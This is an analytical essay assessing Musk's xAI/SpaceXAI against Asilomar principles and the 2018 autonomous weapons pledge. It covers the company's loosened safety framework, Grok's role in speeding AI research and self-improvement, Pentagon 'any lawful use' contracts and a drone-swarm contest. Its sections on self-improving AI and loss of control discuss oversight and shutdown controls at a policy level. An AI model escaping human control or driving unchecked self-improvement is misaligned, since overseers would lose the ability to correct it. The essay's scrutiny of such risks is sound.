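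The current framework, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and has no numerical limits. The company promises to proceed only if it finds the risks "acceptable", and it refers to risk tiers without defining them. It gives no reason for removing the numbers, although the Seoul commitments call for public explanations of such changes. It also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it "may" run smaller evaluations when it updates a model. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within eleven weeks.

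The new version is better in some respects. It requires evaluation before public release, adds large-scale manipulation to the list of risks, and aims to protect the models from state-backed thieves and insiders. The old version aimed only to stop "a motivated non-state actor". Vague language about acceptable risk is also common across the industry. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at specified danger levels.

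xAI stands out for the gap between its safety plan and its owner's warnings. Musk says that humans will inevitably lose control of AI, but xAI's framework calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative" and covers them in a few general paragraphs.

Musk could reply, in the spirit of Soares's objection, that spending money on a disaster nobody can prevent is pointless. But his case for building AI first depends on training still affecting how an AI behaves after humans lose control of it. If he believes that it does, the most useful precaution is to measure a model's values before release. xAI proposed those measurements in February 2025 and then dropped them. The conduct is *contrary* to Principle 21 because the plan is far smaller than Musk's warnings imply it should be, and he has the power to enlarge it.

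### Self-improving AI

Whether SpaceXAI complies with Principle 22 depends on what it designs Grok to do, how quickly that could accelerate its research, and what limits it imposes.

The design part is easier to establish than it was in 2025. Grok 4.5 generated some of the examples on which SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6, and other models screened out the bad ones. This practice is common and does not by itself amount to a runaway loop, since people still choose the goals and run the training. But the company also advertises "AI research enablement" as an area in which Grok 4.6 has improved. It trained the model to optimise kernels, the low-level programs that determine how fast AI chips work. The Grok 4.6 card and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* both include a group of tests called "R&D enablement". Helping to build better AI is therefore a purpose of these models, not just a side effect of their programming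 ability.

The speed of AI self-improvement at xAI is unknown. In all three 2025 versions of its framework, xAI said it might assess and publish how much of its code its own models write. The 2026 version omits that item. Without that figure, or a better measure of the models' contribution to research as a whole, an outsider cannot tell whether xAI has a useful programming assistant or the beginning of a self-reinforcing process.

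The framework describes only general controls. SpaceXAI tests agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in closed environments, monitors its systems and may shut one down if it becomes too dangerous. The framework sets no threshold for skill at AI research and does not discuss automating that research. The Grok 4.6 card includes the research tests among the model's selling points, and the company's list of safety topics omits them.

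SpaceXAI's main rivals have been more explicit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists automated AI research among the dangers for which companies' safety policies have set thresholds. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set one at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's policy that year set one at a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Both companies have since loosened their promises about what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Publishing a threshold therefore guarantees little, but it lets outsiders ask whether a model has reached it, and SpaceXAI has not published one.

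Principle 22 is *untestable* on this evidence. The lack of a published threshold is a failure of planning and counts under Principle 21, but it does not prove that SpaceXAI has no internal controls. Grading Principle 22 would require knowing how much of the company's research Grok carries out, what Grok can change without human approval, who has the authority to stop a training run, and whether anyone has tried to stop one.

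## Military work and autonomous weapons

Musk's views on autonomous weapons are clearer than his views on self-improving AI because he signed at least three other documents about such weapons. Those documents add detail to Principle 18, which says only that an arms race in these weapons "should be avoided".

### The letters and the pledge

In 2015 Musk signed an open letter from AI and robotics researchers warning against autonomous weapons. In August 2017, seven months after Asilomar, he was one of 116 people who wrote to the United Nations about them. Fortune (2017) noted that the press release called for a ban, while the letter was more cautious. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) presents the signers as companies whose technology others could turn into weapons, and urges governments to find "means to prevent an arms race in these weapons".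 *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) lists Musk alongside his companies, including SpaceX.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) went further, because its signers made a promise about their own conduct. They agreed that people must never let a machine decide whether to kill someone, and they promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute (2018) named Musk among the 2,400 individuals who had signed by July.

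The pledge is a stricter test than Principle 18. It covers support as well as manufacture, so a software supplier can break it without building a whole weapon. The signers also argued that "the unilateral actions of a single group" could start an arms race, so they thought one participant's restraint could matter. The pledge still allows some military work, such as launching spy satellites or making a weapon for which a person chooses every target.

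Critics of Musk's military work could be accusing him of supplying a general-purpose AI model to an army, helping to build weapons that choose their own targets, or contributing to an arms race between states, and each accusation needs its own evidence.

### Grok in the Pentagon

The evidence that xAI supplies a general model is conclusive. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning work done by AI agents, for uses ranging from combat to office administration. All four received the same terms, so xAI's contract is weak evidence about Musk in particular.

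The military later added Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents Grok as a productivity tool. A source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) said people would use such models to make PowerPoint slides faster, not to develop autonomous weapons.

The terms matter much more on classified systems, where the military plans operations and develops weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. Defense One (2026) explains that under this wording, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that governs force in general. Axios reported on 19 February that xAI had accepted the "any lawful use" standard "at any classification level". Four days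 later, *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (Axios, 2026) reported that a defence official had confirmed the company had signed an agreement.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX and seven other companies to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* mentions no exclusion for any type of weapon.

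These terms exclude autonomous weapons only if the law does, and American law does not ban them. The main constraint is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires officials to review such weapons. A company that accepts every lawful use also accepts whatever a later revision of the directive allows. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's 2023 revision added no major new limits on developing these weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026, to be finished within 90 days. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any change that would curtail "human judgement over the use of force".

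The contracts are not public, so xAI could have negotiated a restriction privately. But OpenAI publicised its own. Sam Altman says in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) that the company's agreement reflects a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force". A commander can be responsible for a machine that picks its own targets, so this principle alone does not rule out autonomous targeting. Still, the agreement shows that a supplier could ask for some limits and keep the contract. xAI did not respond when Axios asked about its terms.

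### The drone-swarm contest

The charge that Musk is helping to build autonomous weapons rests mainly on a contest the Pentagon opened on 13 January 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. An official said it would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". Successful companies are to move straight into contracts for fielding the software at scale.

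Manson reported for Bloomberg in February, in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, that SpaceX and xAI were among a handful of entrants the Pentagon had selected. Her sources were anonymous, and neither company commented. Three days later, Axios reported xAI's bid without citing a source and wrongly added that no other leading AI laboratory had entered. Bloomberg later found that Google and Anthropic had also submitted proposals. The error doesn't cast doubt on xAI's own entry, which can reasonably be treated as fact. How far SpaceX and xAI got in the contest does not appear to be public.

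The contest SpaceX and xAI entered has five phases. It starts with software alone and moves on to real vehicles, then to "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which apparently means running a mission from start to finish. Manson reports that SpaceX and xAI expected to work on the entire project. OpenAI, which was supporting another company's bid, limited its part to translating commands and stayed out of drone control, weapons integration and targeting. Some defence officials told Manson that any company's generative AI should only translate orders and not control what the drones do.

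Whether the finished software would be an autonomous weapon in the pledge's sense depends on who chooses the targets. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) describes a related test on 8 January in which one lead drone and three expendable attackers struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would "identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software ran the swarm, said a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Contest software that worked as Auterion described would fall outside the pledge.

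The contest guidance allows for more than that. One of its sample orders tells the vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A person has drawn the line, but the software has to decide what counts as a threat, and if the response is to fire, the software has selected the target. The guidance also requires the software to work when its link to the operator is intermittent, and says it may eventually have to run disconnected from the cloud. An operator who has lost contact cannot approve a strike, but the vehicles could wait for the link to return, so these requirements do not prove that anyone intends the vehicles to kill unsupervised.

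The evidence therefore shows that Musk's companies volunteered to develop software that could run such weapons, but not that they have delivered it.

### What Anthropic and Google did

Anthropic, the natural comparison, also worked with the military. It held the same $200 million contract as xAI, and Claude was the first model on the military's classified systems. The military used Claude in the raid that targeted Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also bid in the drone contest. Entering the contest therefore does not distinguish Musk from his more cautious rivals.

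Anthropic, by contrast, refused contract terms that would make Claude available for all lawful purposes, insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth ordered contractors not to do business with it. Anthropic sued, arguing that the designation was retaliation for its speech.

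Musk could fairly say that Anthropic's treatment shows the risk of refusing, and he had a lot to lose. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) puts the government's share of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue at about a fifth, or roughly $3.7 billion. But he had more leverage than Anthropic, because SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025 and the Pentagon could not easily have replaced it.

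Google's experience weakens the excuse further, at least for the contest. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew on 11 February, after the Pentagon had accepted its proposal and after an internal ethics review. The Pentagon still included Google in the classified agreements in May. SpaceX could probably have left the contest, or restricted its role as OpenAI did, without being treated as Anthropic was.

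### Feeding an arms race

The United States is competing to field autonomous weapons. The Department of War (2026) headed its AI strategy "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", and the general who runs the unit behind the drone contest wants "to overwhelm our adversaries". Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are now working to deadlines for setting it up.

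SpaceX's contribution to this is much harder to judge. The Pentagon now has eight companies on its classified networks and would hardly slow down if one left. xAI's influence was probably greatest in February, when Claude was the only model on those networks and officials were threatening to remove it. xAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused, which gave the Pentagon a possible replacement and made the threat more credible. Axios doubted that Grok could fully replace Claude, so the effect may have been small, but it worked against the only supplier then holding out for a limit on autonomous weapons.

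### The defence

Since neither of Musk's companies answered Bloomberg's or Axios' questions, the best available defence comes from the Pentagon's own arguments.

One argument is that the military, which answers to elected leaders and the law, should decide how to use force, rather than technology executives. Officials also told Axios that they could not negotiate with a supplier over individual uses. The argument is strong, since few people would want Musk to hold a veto over American defence policy. But a company that declines to supply a particular use does not veto it, because the military can buy from someone else.

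The appeal to lawful use also fails as an answer to the 2018 pledge, because what Musk promised not to support is still largely lawful. The signers wanted laws against autonomous weapons, observed that there were none, and promised to hold themselves to a higher standard in the meantime. According to the Future of Life Institute, 123 countries agreed in December 2016 to begin formal talks under the UN convention on conventional weapons, and 19 of them already wanted a ban. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. The governments' expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026, but any text agreed there would still need ratification, and no treaty ban was in force at the start of December.

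Deterrence is a better argument. If China deploys autonomous swarms and the United States does not, American restraint will not have prevented an arms race, and the United States may lose it. Some of these weapons would also save lives, for example by shooting down incoming drones faster than a person could react. Axios reports a concern that such a weapon might also fire on a civilian aircraft, and one of its sources asks whether even a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour is acceptable. At that rate, 10,000 independent decisions would carry about a 1% chance of at least one failure. A government might reasonably accept that risk in a war. But deterrence is a reason to abandon the pledge, so a signatory who finds it convincing should say publicly that he has changed his mind.

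The remaining defence is that the military keeps humans in control. The contest announcement calls the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. But a person can understand a strike without deciding on it. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. This safeguard is real, but the Pentagon can remove it without asking its suppliers, and xAI's known terms give the company no say.

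### Two grades

The conduct is *in tension* with Principle 18. Supplying Grok for general use doesn't breach it, and there is no evidence that SpaceX has supplied an autonomous weapon or the AI that runs one. But Musk's companies made an arms race harder to avoid by entering the contest for the whole project and accepting terms without an exclusion.

Under the 2018 pledge, the grade is *contrary*. Musk promised not to support the development of these weapons, and then let his companies compete to build software for lethal drone swarms, with no known limit on targeting. He controlled both companies and could have set the limits that OpenAI set. This grade is less certain than the one for Principle 21 because it depends partly on a contest whose results are unknown. If SpaceX's software requires a person to choose every target, or if its contracts contain an unpublished exclusion for autonomous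 weapons, the grade should be *in tension*, as it is for Principle 21.
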